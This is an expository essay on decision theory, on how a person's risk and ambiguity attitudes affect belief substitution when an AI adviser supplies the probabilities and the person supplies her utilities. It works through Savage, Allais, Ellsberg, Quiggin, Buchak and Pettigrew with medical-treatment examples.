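# Risk and ambiguity attitudes when an AI supplies the probabilities and a person supplies the values

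## Probabilities from the AI, values from the person: how the division works under expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Under its standard rule, a person multiplies the value of each possible result of an option by its probability, adds these products to get the option's expected utility, and chooses the option with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli proposed an early form of the rule in the eighteenth century to explain why people refuse to pay much for gambles with an enormous average payoff. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms about gambles with known probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the derivation to events whose probabilities are not given, so that an observer could infer both a person's probabilities and her values from her choices.

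The expected utility rule combines probabilities and utilities, which can come from different parties. An AI system may estimate better than a patient how likely a treatment is to work, while the patient knows better what recovery is worth to her. A common proposal for AI advisers and agents is therefore to take the probabilities from the AI and the values from the *principal*, the person the AI advises or acts for. Under expected utility the proposal looks simple, since everything about the principal that bears on her choice is either a probability or a utility. Many people, however, also have an attitude to uncertainty itself. They pay extra for certainty, or they avoid gambles whose odds they do not know. Economists and philosophers have built several theories that represent this attitude separately from probabilities and utilities, and in those theories it is much less clear what the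 AI may replace.

### States, outcomes and the formula

Savage built his theory from four components, which *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) lays out. A state is one way the world might be. An outcome is something that can happen to the person. An option assigns an outcome to every state, and a preference relation ranks the options. Savage's example was a cook making an omelet, with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. His options are to break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The two states are that the egg is good and that it is rotten. The outcomes range from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs destroyed, and some of those in between include a saucer to wash.

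For an option f and states s₁ to sₙ, the expected utility is

EU(f) = p(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + … + p(sₙ)·u(f(sₙ)),

where p(s) is the probability the person gives to state s, f(s) is the outcome of f in that state, and u is a number for how much she values that outcome. She prefers the option with the larger sum.

A *risk attitude* is the way a person ranks gambles whose probabilities are known. Under expected utility, it is just the curvature of the person's utility function, u. Suppose someone's utility for money is the square root of the amount, and she can choose between $50 for certain and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. The $50 has a utility of about 7.07 and the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she takes the $50. She would prefer any sure sum above $25 to the coin flip. Ghirardato and Marinacci (2000) argue in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Separation of Utility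 and Beliefs* that, for a person who maximises expected utility, any risk-averse behaviour is equivalent to a concave utility function, one that flattens out as the amounts grow.

### Belief substitution in a medical choice

Suppose the principal is a patient choosing between two treatments. The safe one gives partial recovery for certain. The risky one gives full recovery if it works and no recovery if it fails. She values full recovery at 1, partial recovery at 0.25 and no recovery at 0.

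| | The risky treatment would work | The risky treatment would not work |
|---|---|---|
| Safe treatment | partial recovery (0.25) | partial recovery (0.25) |
| Risky treatment | full recovery (1) | no recovery (0) |

She thinks the risky treatment has a chance p = 0.2 of working. Its expected utility is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, against 0.25 for the safe treatment, so she chooses the safe one. An AI adviser with better evidence puts the chance at 0.4. *Belief substitution* means replacing the principal's probabilities with the AI's while holding everything else about her fixed. Here it raises the expected utility of the risky treatment to 0.4, leaves the safe one at 0.25, and reverses the choice. The risky treatment has the higher expected utility only when p is above 0.25, so an AI estimate of 0.24 would not have changed her choice. Belief substitution assumes that the AI's estimate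 deserves enough trust to replace hers, which has to be established separately.

Using the AI's probability in place of her own does not change her risk attitude, because that attitude is already part of her utilities. Suppose that full recovery means twenty more active years and partial recovery means two. By her own estimate, the risky treatment offers four years on average and the safe one offers two, so a patient who cared only about the average would take the risky one. She declines it because she values two years a quarter as much as twenty, whereas a linear utility would value them a tenth as much. With the AI's probability, the average rises to eight years, and she accepts the risky treatment.

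### What makes the division well defined

Savage's theorem lets us treat a person's probabilities and utilities as two separate things. If her preferences over a rich enough set of options satisfy his postulates, they can be represented by expected utility with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. If an adviser rescales her utilities from u to a·u + b, with a > 0, every expected utility is rescaled in the same way, so the ranking doesn't change, whichever probabilities the adviser uses.

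Separating a person's probabilities from her utilities takes a rich set of options. A cook who breaks the sixth egg straight into the bowl may be confident that it is good, or may just dislike washing saucers. His choice among three acts does not show which, but further choices can. Gaifman and Liu's version of the derivation begins with two fixed outcomes, one better than the other. A bet on an event gives the better outcome if the event occurs and the worse one otherwise, and a person thinks one event more probable than another if she would rather bet on it. Once these comparisons have yielded numerical probabilities, the utility of any option ranked between the two outcomes is the probability of an event for which she is indifferent between the bet and that option.

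In the medical case, she answers two kinds of question about a lottery of 100 equally likely tickets, in which each winning ticket brings full recovery and each losing one brings none. First, how many winning tickets would make the lottery as good as partial recovery for certain? She answers 25, so her utility for partial recovery is 0.25. Second, how many would make it as good as the risky treatment? She answers 20, so her probability that the treatment works is 0.2. News about the treatment can change her second answer but not her first, so the AI's report can replace the second without affecting the first, as long as she and the AI agree about the lottery.

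### When an outcome is worth more in one state than in another

All of this assumes that an outcome has the same value in every state. Aumann (1987) challenged this assumption in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. A man loves his wife, who must undergo a dangerous operation. He can choose to receive $100 if she survives or $100 if a coin lands heads. He may think the two events equally likely and still bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him if she died. An observer who infers probabilities from his bets will wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably live.

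One natural repair is to describe outcomes more fully, so that "$100 with my wife alive" and "$100 without her" are different outcomes. Savage leaned toward this, but his theory needs options that deliver the same outcome in every state. In his reply to Aumann, he was willing to imagine the wife dying medically and yet returning to her husband in good health. Gaifman and Liu find the same problem in Savage's omelet example, where the outcome "six-egg omelet" has to be available even if the sixth egg is rotten, which would take a miracle. They show that problems with finitely many options and outcomes need only two outcomes that are available in every state. But each of the two must still have the same value in every state, and choices cannot confirm that it does.

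Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that a person's choices determine her probabilities and utilities only in combination. Suppose she maximises expected utility with probabilities p and utilities u and, for simplicity, gives no state a probability of zero. Pick any other probabilities q that also avoid zero, and define a new utility for each state, u_s(x) = [p(s)/q(s)]·u(x). When expected utility is calculated with q and u_s, the q's cancel, so every option keeps the same expected utility and every choice stays the same. Picking out one pair of probabilities and utilities requires the further assumption that utility does not depend on the state, and no choice she makes tests that assumption.

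This matters in practice to an adviser who means to replace one member of the pair, as the following two descriptions of the same patient illustrate.

| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| Her chance that the risky treatment works | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Full / partial / no recovery, if it would work | 1 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.1 / 0 |
| Full / partial / no recovery, if it would not | 1 / 0.25 / 0 | 1.6 / 0.4 / 0 |
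| Safe against risky, on her own beliefs | 0.25 against 0.2 | 0.25 against 0.2 |
| Safe against risky, with the AI's 0.4 | 0.25 against 0.4 | 0.28 against 0.16 |

Both descriptions fit every choice she makes before the AI reports, but they lead to opposite advice afterwards. Under description B, she should switch only if the AI puts the chance above 4/7, about 0.57. Description B could be reasonable. For example, the risky treatment might fail only against an inherited form of the disease, and a mother with that form may care far more about staying well because her children may have it too.

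Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made the point in 1990 with money alone, in an example that Baccelli retells. Suppose a dollar buys one euro if some event E happens and half a euro if it does not. A person is indifferent between receiving a dollar if E happens and receiving a dollar if it does not. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states infers that her probability for E is 1/2. But a euro is worth two dollars if E does not happen and only one if it does, so she values a euro paid if E does not happen twice as highly as a euro paid if it does. An observer who assumes that euros have constant worth therefore infers a probability of 1/3. Both observers start from the same preferences, so the probability they infer depends on which currency they assume has constant worth.

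Economists have responded in several ways. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that utility may depend on events and give axioms for preferences of that kind. They find that many probability functions fit these preferences, then offer an economic reason for choosing one. Jacques Drèze studied cases where the person can influence which state occurs, because her efforts then provide information that her bets don't. Others would also count what people say about their beliefs as evidence. This breaks the traditional rule in economics that only choices count, but an AI adviser doesn't need to follow that rule. The adviser can ask the husband how likely he thinks his wife is to live and what $100 would mean to him if she died, so the exception is manageable in practice if someone asks these questions.

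Baccelli argues that many theories that generalise expected utility are less exposed to this problem. In these theories a person evaluates different options with different probabilities, so a single adjustment of utility in each state can no longer compensate for all the options at once. If those probabilities vary enough (he requires as many linearly independent probability assignments as there are states), choices rule out every rival description with state-dependent utilities. The result holds only if any dependence of utility on the state is the same for every option. He also warns that choices then seem to reveal a blend of belief and attitudes such as aversion to uncertainty, which is a different obstacle to replacing the person's beliefs with the AI's.

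### Choices that fit no pair of probability and utility

State-dependent utility allows too many descriptions of a person's preferences, but some preferences have no expected-utility description at all. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais presented economists in Paris with choices of the following kind, shown here as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
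|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Option 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people choose 1A over 1B, for the sake of a certain million, and 2B over 2A, since the chances of winning are nearly equal and the larger prize is much larger. Allais held that both preferences could be reasonable. Set the utility of nothing at 0, and write a, b and c for the probabilities of the three groups of tickets. The first preference requires

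(a + b + c)·u(1m) > b·u(5m) + c·u(1m), so (a + b)·u(1m) > b·u(5m).

The second requires b·u(5m) > (a + b)·u(1m). No utility function satisfies both, whether or not a, b and c are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89. An AI adviser could not remove the contradiction by correcting the person's probabilities, which need no correction anyway because everyone agrees on the odds.

In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black. Most would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Set the utility of $100 at 1 and of nothing at 0. The first preference requires p(red) > p(black). The second requires p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), and hence p(black) > p(red), so no probability function is consistent with both preferences.

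State-dependent utility cannot reconcile the Allais and Ellsberg choices with expected utility. In each pair of options, both give the same result in some states, tickets 12–100 in Allais's case and the yellow ball in Ellsberg's. Under any expected utility formula, those states add the same amount to both options and so cancel, even if money is worth different amounts in different states. Ghirardato and Marinacci call this property state separability, and most theories built to accommodate Allais and Ellsberg weaken it. One family keeps a single probability function and adds a *risk function*, which turns the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a decision weight. Another replaces the single probability function with a *set of priors*, the probability distributions the person takes seriously, and gives more weight to those under which an option does worse. People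 who make Ellsberg's choices show an *ambiguity attitude*, which means they favour or avoid a gamble because its probabilities are unknown.

### Three tests for an attitude to uncertainty

Belief substitution changes a person's beliefs and keeps everything else about them fixed, so it makes sense only if everything else is well defined. For any theory with a separate attitude to uncertainty, this requires that the attitude can be identified from choices, that it stays the same when information changes, and that the AI reports something the attitude can apply to.

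If choices do not identify the attitude, two descriptions of a principal can both fit all her past choices but imply different conclusions about what she should do once the AI supplies the probabilities, as the patient's two descriptions did. Expected utility avoids this problem if we assume that utility does not depend on the state.

Stability matters because the AI's report is new information. Ghirardato and Marinacci motivate the separation of utility from belief by the view that "tastes are constant, whereas beliefs change with new information". The patient's utilities fit that view well, because they rest on comparisons between partial recovery and a ticket lottery, and a better estimate of the treatment gives her no reason to revise them. But if an attitude shifted with each report, an adviser who measured it beforehand and held it fixed would be relying on an attitude the patient no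 longer had.

Aversion to unknown odds, even when it is identified and stable, affects choices only if some odds are unknown. The curvature of utility can affect choices even when each probability is a single number. Suppose an AI reports a probability of one third for black in Ellsberg's urn, with no range and no indication of its confidence. If that number replaces the person's beliefs, the odds are no longer unknown. She should then be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, although before the report she would have paid to bet on red instead of black.

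## Risk attitudes that sit in neither part: rank-dependent and risk-weighted utility

Ellsberg's urn shows an attitude to unknown odds, but people also depart from expected utility when they know every probability, as Allais's choices show. To deal with such cases, the economist John Quiggin published rank-dependent utility in 1982 for gambles with given probabilities, and the philosopher Lara Buchak later extended it to a person's own probabilities as risk-weighted utility. Both theories keep a probability function and a utility function and add a risk function, r. If a principal has such a function, an adviser who combines only the AI's probabilities and the principal's utilities leaves out the principal's risk function, which can change which option the principal prefers.

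### Weighting outcomes by rank

If a person discounts probabilities by transforming each one separately, her choices can violate stochastic dominance, the requirement that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one never makes an option less attractive. For example, if r(p) = p², she values a gamble with an even chance of outcomes worth 1 and 0.99 at 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.4975. She would then turn the gamble down for a sure outcome worth 0.5, although the gamble cannot give her less than 0.99. Diecidue and Wakker (2001), in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, treat implausible violations of this kind as a mathematical defect in a decision model.

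Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, avoided the problem by transforming the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Order the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The decision weight of xᵢ is

r(probability of xᵢ or better) − r(probability of something better than xᵢ),

and the value of the gamble is the sum of the utilities multiplied by these weights. The function r starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never decreases. The weights always add up to 1, because consecutive terms cancel. For the gamble between 1 and 0.99, the better outcome has weight 0.25 and the worse one 0.75, which gives 0.9925. Questions later arose about the mathematics of Quiggin's analysis, and Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, showed that a minor change to his axioms repairs it.

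Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, arrives at the same numbers by a different route, which makes the role of r easier to see. Her procedure starts with the worst outcome, which the person is sure to reach or exceed. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that improvement:

REU(f) = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

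One of Buchak's examples of risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The gambler is certain of at least $1, has a ½ chance of at least $1 more, and has a ¼ chance of $2 beyond that. If utility is linear in money, the expected utility is 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2. The risk function r(p) = p² squares these probabilities, so the REU is 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375. Quiggin's weights give the same total, with 3/4 on the $1, 3/16 on the $2 and 1/16 on the $4.

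If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r is convex, like p², improvements over the worst case get less weight than their probability. At the extremes, the person considers only the worst outcome if r is zero for every probability below 1, and only the best if r is 1 for every probability above zero.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, points out that the weight on an outcome depends on both its probability and the probability of a strictly better outcome. An AI adviser therefore has to forecast the whole distribution of outcomes before anyone can weight any one of them. Quiggin's rank-dependent utility takes the probabilities as given, whereas in Buchak's risk-weighted utility they are the person's own degrees of belief, which an AI adviser would replace.

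### Why Buchak counts the risk function as a third attitude

Buchak compares two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Under expected utility theory, both must have a utility function that flattens out. This misdescribes Bob and leads to bad predictions about his other choices.

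Suppose a person who maximises expected utility with a concave utility function would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever her wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all. Hardly anyone would do that. If Bob has a linear utility for money and r(p) = p², he declines the small bet, since −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5, but accepts the large one if the possible gain exceeds $3,000. The same r also produces Allais's choices for a person to whom $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million.

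These cases show that r fits choices better than curvature alone. Buchak argues that r represents a distinct attitude because choosing means to an end takes three judgments. A person has to judge how much she wants each outcome, how likely each option is to bring it about, and how much a guarantee of something decent is worth compared with a possibility of something much better. Two people who agree on every probability and every utility can still differ on the third judgment. Expected utility theory requires everyone to go by the average, but Buchak sees no more reason for rationality to require this than to require everyone to have the same utility function. *Taking risks on behalf of another* (Thoma 2023) describes a growing number of decision theorists who also hold that rational people may be more or less averse to risk even when they value outcomes in exactly the same way.

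Buchak holds that r measures how a person goes about realising their aims when they cannot be sure of realising them all. In her view, r is not a belief about how likely things are to go badly, because people try to make their beliefs fit the world. Nor is it a desire for more or less risk, because people try to make the world fit their desires.

The claim that r contains no belief needs defending, because a pessimist could make the same choices. Suppose Bob is indifferent between a gamble that pays $10 on heads and $150 on tails and one that pays nothing on heads and $170 on tails. He is then willing to give up $20 on tails to gain $10 on heads when heads is the worse result. But he prefers a gamble that pays $100 on heads and $70 on tails to one that pays $110 on heads and $50 on tails, so he rejects the same exchange when heads is the better result. A linear utility function with r(½)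 = 1/3 would produce these choices, but so would a habit of thinking heads more likely whenever it is the worse result for him.

Buchak excludes the second explanation with an axiom, Strong Comparative Probability, which together with her other axioms guarantees a stable probability function. One event is more probable than another exactly when the person always prefers to attach the better of two outcomes to it, whatever happens in the rest of the gamble. Bob's probability for heads is then the same whether heads is good or bad for him, and only the weight he gives heads varies. An AI that mistook his decision weights for his beliefs would correct them and unintentionally erase his risk attitude.

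### Putting in the AI's forecast

The patient choosing between two treatments now has a risk function, r(p) = p². Her utilities are still 1 for full recovery, 0.25 for partial recovery and 0 for none. The safe treatment is worth 0.25, because r doesn't change the value of a certain outcome. By her own estimate, the risky treatment has a 0.2 chance of working, so it is worth 0 + r(0.2) × (1 − 0) = 0.04.

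With the AI's forecast of 0.4, the value of the risky treatment rises to r(0.4) = 0.16. This is still less than 0.25, so she stays with the safe treatment, although the same forecast led the patient who maximises expected utility to switch. With a forecast of 0.6, the risky treatment would be worth 0.36 and she would take it. The table gives the forecast at which patients with the same utilities but different risk functions should switch treatments.

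| Risk function | Value of the risky treatment at the AI's 0.4 | She switches if the forecast exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| r(p) = p | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| r(p) = p² | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| r(p) = p³ | 0.06 | 0.63 |

For a patient who looks only at the worst outcome, no forecast short of certainty would matter.

Belief substitution in this example replaced 0.2 with 0.4 and kept u and r. That makes sense only if a single probability function underlies her choices. Savage's derivation of such a function cannot be used here, because it relies on a principle that also forces her to maximise expected utility. *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (Machina and Schmeidler, 1992) derives probabilities from choices without that principle. A person whose choices meet its conditions is *probabilistically sophisticated*: one probability function underlies all her choices,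 she is indifferent between any two options that give every outcome the same probability, and she never prefers a stochastically dominated option. She may otherwise depart from expected utility.

Buchak combines their axioms with a set that Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker devised for a related theory. The resulting theorem yields a unique probability function, a unique risk function, and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. Because the theorem separates these functions, the AI's forecast can replace the person's probability function while their risk and utility functions are kept.

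Probabilistic sophistication also means that she could understand belief substitution without a formula. After the forecast, the risky treatment is the same to her as a lottery in which 40 of 100 tickets bring full recovery, and her existing attitude to such lotteries determines her choice. When there are only two options, the adviser could describe the lottery and ask her. An agent that has to make many choices on her behalf cannot ask each time, so it needs r as a third input.

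A separate r also helps rule out the rival descriptions that state-dependent utilities allow. The patient's own probability that the treatment works is 0.2. She gives that state a weight of r(0.2) = 0.04 when it is the better state for her, but she would give it 1 − r(0.8) = 0.36 if it were the worse one, as it would be in a bet against the treatment. No single set of adjusted utilities can compensate for both weights. This is an instance of Baccelli's result and is subject to its proviso.

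Because r is a function of probabilities and does not refer to particular events, a new forecast changes its input but not r itself. The theory guarantees this by construction, but only measurement can establish whether real patients keep the same r after a discouraging forecast. r also works with ordinary single-number probabilities, so it can be used when the AI reports only 0.4.

The condition of a single probability function excludes someone who makes Ellsberg's choices, so the derivations of Savage and of Machina and Schmeidler do not apply to her. Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on "Small" Domains*, starts from this fact and derives probabilities only for a smaller class of events that she treats as ordinary risks. An adviser could replace her probabilities for those events, but she has no single probability to replace for the others.

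### Eliciting utilities on the wrong assumption

An adviser needs to know the patient's utilities, but the usual method of measuring them gives the wrong result for anyone with a risk function. An analyst asks how many winning tickets, out of 100, would make a lottery for full recovery as good as partial recovery for certain. The patient who maximises expected utility says 25. The patient with r(p) = p² says 50, because r(0.5) = 0.25. If the analyst assumes expected utility, he records her utility for partial recovery as 0.5, twice the true figure.

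Her risk attitude does not change her answer to the question about belief. She finds the risky treatment as good as a lottery with 20 winning tickets, because r(0.2) is on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The ticket lottery therefore measures her probabilities correctly, although it mismeasures her utilities.

Suppose two more treatments become available. The AI forecasts that option C has a 0.5 chance of partial recovery and a 0.5 chance of full recovery, and that option D has a 0.7 chance of full recovery and a 0.3 chance of no recovery.

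| | Option C | Option D | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own attitudes | 0.25 + r(0.5) × 0.75 = 0.4375 | r(0.7) = 0.49 | D |
| The analyst's record | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 | C |

The analyst recommends C but she would prefer D, even though the AI's probabilities are right and she answered the analyst's question honestly. To her, D is as good as holding 70 winning tickets in a hundred for full recovery, and C is as good as holding about 66, so following the advice is like giving up about four winning tickets.

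The mistake is dangerous because the analyst's first checks will not reveal it. Suppose a person finds some outcome x as good as a chance q of full recovery, with no recovery otherwise. Then r(q) = u(x), but the analyst records q as the utility of x. Later the person has to choose between x for certain and a chance p of full recovery, on the same terms. She takes the gamble if r(p) is greater than u(x), which equals r(q). If r is strictly increasing, as it is in Pettigrew (2014), *Buchak on risk and rationality*, this happens exactly when p is greater than q. The analyst compares p with q directly, so he always reaches the same conclusion as she does. His utility for x is too high by just the amount that makes up for his leaving the probability unweighted.

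This covers the choice between the safe and the risky treatment at every forecast. When the AI forecasts 0.4, the analyst correctly recommends the safe treatment because 0.4 is below 0.5. He could check a hundred choices of this form and find no errors. But option C is a gamble between partial recovery and a better result. Her true weight on partial recovery is 0.75 and the analyst uses 0.5, so the two errors no longer cancel.

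Another patient might really maximise expected utility and value partial recovery at 0.5. She would give the same answers as the first patient to all hundred questions, and the analyst's advice to take C would be right for her. The two patients would differ if asked how many winning tickets would make a lottery for full recovery as good as C. The expected-utility maximiser would say 75, and the patient with the risk function would say 66.

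Health economists call the question about partial recovery a standard gamble and use it to assign numbers to health states. The problem has been in their literature for decades. Canjels and Peters (1990), in *Testing the Rank-Order Approach to Utility for Money and Health States*, noted that adopting a rank-dependent theory could affect the method. They ran a preliminary experiment with money and with health states, partly to see how much people's distortion of probabilities depends on the prizes. If it does, correcting the standard gamble with an r measured on money would replace one error with another.

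### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities when Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a way to measure utilities that does not depend on r. In their trade-off method, the person always compares two gambles, rather than a gamble and a sure outcome, and the resulting utilities are correct under both expected utility and rank-dependent utility.

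The patient's case illustrates the steps, assuming partial recovery again means two more active years and full recovery means twenty. The analyst bases the two gambles on a draw from 100 tickets and asks the patient to fill in x so that she finds them equally good.

| Question | First gamble (tickets 1–20 / tickets 21–100) | Second gamble (tickets 1–20 / tickets 21–100) | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
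| 1 | 0 years / 25 years | x years / 20 years | 2 |
| 2 | 2 years / 25 years | x years / 20 years | 6 |
| 3 | 6 years / 25 years | x years / 20 years | 12 |
| 4 | 12 years / 25 years | x years / 20 years | 20 |

In every question, moving from the first gamble to the second loses her the difference between 25 and 20 years on tickets 21–100. The improvement on tickets 1–20 has to make up for that loss. Tickets 1–20 never have the better result, so they have the same decision weight throughout, which we can call w. Her first answer then means that

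w·[u(2) − u(0)] = (1 − w)·[u(25) − u(20)],

and her second that

w·[u(6) − u(2)] = (1 − w)·[u(25) − u(20)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so u(2) − u(0) equals u(6) − u(2), whatever w is. The remaining answers add two more steps of the same size, so utility rises in four equal steps from zero to twenty years. Two years is the first step, which puts partial recovery at 0.25. The analyst needed neither r nor the number of tickets. Wakker and Deneffe stress that the method works when the probabilities are ambiguous or unknown.

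This works because the worse result stays on the same tickets. Buchak calls gambles *comonotonic* if they rank the possible events in the same order from worst to best. Expected utility requires that if two improvements compensate for the same loss in one pair of gambles, they do so in every pair. Buchak's axioms differ by requiring this only among comonotonic gambles. The trade-off method uses only comonotonic gambles, where the two theories agree, so its results are valid whether a person follows expected utility or Buchak's theory.

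Once the analyst has the utilities, they can use the standard gamble to measure r. The patient finds two years for certain as good as 50 winning tickets for twenty years, so r(0.5) = 0.25. She finds six years as good as about 71 tickets, so r(0.71) is about 0.5, and twelve years as good as about 87, so r(0.87) is about 0.75. These three points lie on the curve r(p) = p². With u, r and the AI's forecasts, the analyst can rank C and D correctly.

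The method is more demanding for the person, as Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge. It usually takes a few more questions, and the lotteries are somewhat more complicated. Each answer is used in the next question, so an early mistake affects everything after it. The method also needs an outcome that the analyst can vary by small amounts, such as money or years of life. A state of health that doesn't come in degrees would first have to be placed on such a scale.

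Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on money and on length of life. People were more averse to risk when life was at stake, but their utilities were similarly curved in the two cases. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra caution apparently came from stronger departures from expected utility. If that is right, people may have something like a different r for health than for money, and an AI that learned a person's risk function from her investments should not apply it to her medical treatment without checking.

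### Putting the risk attitude back into utility

A defender of expected utility can reply that r is unnecessary. If the patient minds having gambled and lost, then "no recovery after passing up a sure partial recovery" is a different outcome from "no recovery" and can have a lower utility. Once the outcomes include everything she cares about, she may maximise expected utility, and the division into probabilities and values would be complete again.

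Without limits, this move can explain any choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that Buchak, Baccelli and Philippe Mongin all complain that it would make expected utility trivial. He also quotes a limit John Broome proposed in 1991, which treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Schwarz rejects this limit because someone may prefer one outcome to another even when rationality requires indifference. An AI adviser would regularly meet such people, and to apply Broome's limit it would also have to settle which preferences are rational before describing their options.

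Richard Pettigrew worked out a more exact version in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2020), which defends expected utility against theories such as Buchak's. An earlier draft, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), gives the construction in detail. It assigns utilities to pairs of an outcome and the option that led to it. The utility of a pair is the utility of getting that outcome for certain, multiplied by the ratio of the outcome's decision weight to its probability. Multiplying this new utility by the probability gives the decision weight times the old utility, so the new expected utility always equals the old risk-weighted utility.

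For the best outcome of a gamble, the factor is r(p)/p, which equals p when r(p) = p². The AI forecasts a 0.4 chance of full recovery through the risky treatment, so full recovery by that route has a utility of 0.4, compared with 1 for a certain full recovery. The expected utility is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, as before. Pettigrew thinks this is psychologically reasonable, because a risk-averse person who gets the top prize knows she was lucky and values it less than the same prize from an option that guaranteed it.

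The trouble for belief substitution is that the factor contains p. When the AI changes the probability, the patient's utility for "full recovery through the risky treatment" changes as well. An adviser who followed the recipe of expected utility, replacing the probabilities and holding the utilities fixed, would go wrong in either direction:

| | Patient who starts at 0.2 | Patient who starts at 0.8 |
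|---|---|---|
| Her utility for full recovery through the risky treatment | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The AI's forecast | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Risky treatment, with that utility held fixed | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Risky treatment, with r held fixed | r(0.6) = 0.36 | r(0.4) = 0.16 |
| Advice, against 0.25 for the safe treatment | safe, though she prefers risky | risky, though she prefers safe |

The adviser can avoid the error by recomputing the utilities after each forecast, but that requires the risk function r. Although the redescription has only two functions, the adviser still has to obtain probabilities, utilities and r from the patient and the AI.

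In Pettigrew's theorem, the probability function and the new utility function are unique only if the new utilities encode an attitude to risk in the way that r prescribes. Each pair of an outcome and an option belongs to a single option, so without this constraint, comparing two options reveals nothing about the utilities in any other. An observer could then pick any probability function and find utilities to match. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, calls this a proliferation problem. It is a more severe form of the difficulty with the two descriptions of the patient under state-dependent utility, because the observer faces no constraint across options. No probabilities would count as hers, so an adviser would have no definite ones to replace.

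Buchak originally argued that every redescription either leaves the utilities so free that they proliferate or constrains them so tightly that they become inconsistent. Her example of inconsistency is a gamble with r(p) = p² whose best outcome has probability 0.4 and whose two middle outcomes have equal utility and probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Because the middle outcomes are tied, either can be ranked higher. If the outcome with probability 0.2 ranks lower, its utility is multiplied by 1.2 and the other's by 0.9. If it ranks higher, the factors are 1.0 and 1.3. The same outcome of the same gamble would then have two different utilities. Pettigrew treats tied outcomes as a block, so both get a factor of 1.1, and Buchak concedes that this escapes her dilemma.

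She also objects that the order of the new utilities depends on where the original scale has its zero. In a gamble whose outcomes have utilities of 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome has the lowest. Subtracting 5 from each original utility changes none of the person's preferences, but the new utilities become −3.4, 0 and 0.4, and the best outcome has the highest. If there is any fact about how the person ranks these outcomes, the new utility function cannot represent it. Buchak calls the function a "muddle" of two attitudes with separate roles. This is also a practical problem for an adviser, since nobody could ask a patient for such a number and expect a meaningful answer.

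Buchak and Pettigrew also disagree about whether utilities may attach to options at all. Buchak holds that decision theory describes reasoning from ends to means, so utilities should attach only to ends. Pettigrew answers that people reasonably care how an outcome came about, as Bernard Williams argued about killing. Someone may think a death he causes is worse than the same death caused by someone else. This seems right about killing and may be right about gambling. But the argument shows only that a person can have values about having taken a risk. Those values will depend on the size of the risk, which the AI's forecast changes.

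The patient could, however, have a fixed value for every size of risk. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley build on that idea in *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people can desire any proposition. They include propositions about objective chances, so a person can have a stronger or weaker desire that "the chance of full recovery is 0.4". If no recovery counts as zero, expected utility in its usual form requires this desire to be exactly 0.4 times as strong as the desire for full recovery. Stefánsson and Bradley do not think rationality requires this. For the patient with r(p) = p², the desire is 0.16 times as strong, and plotting this ratio for every chance from 0 to 1 reproduces her risk function.

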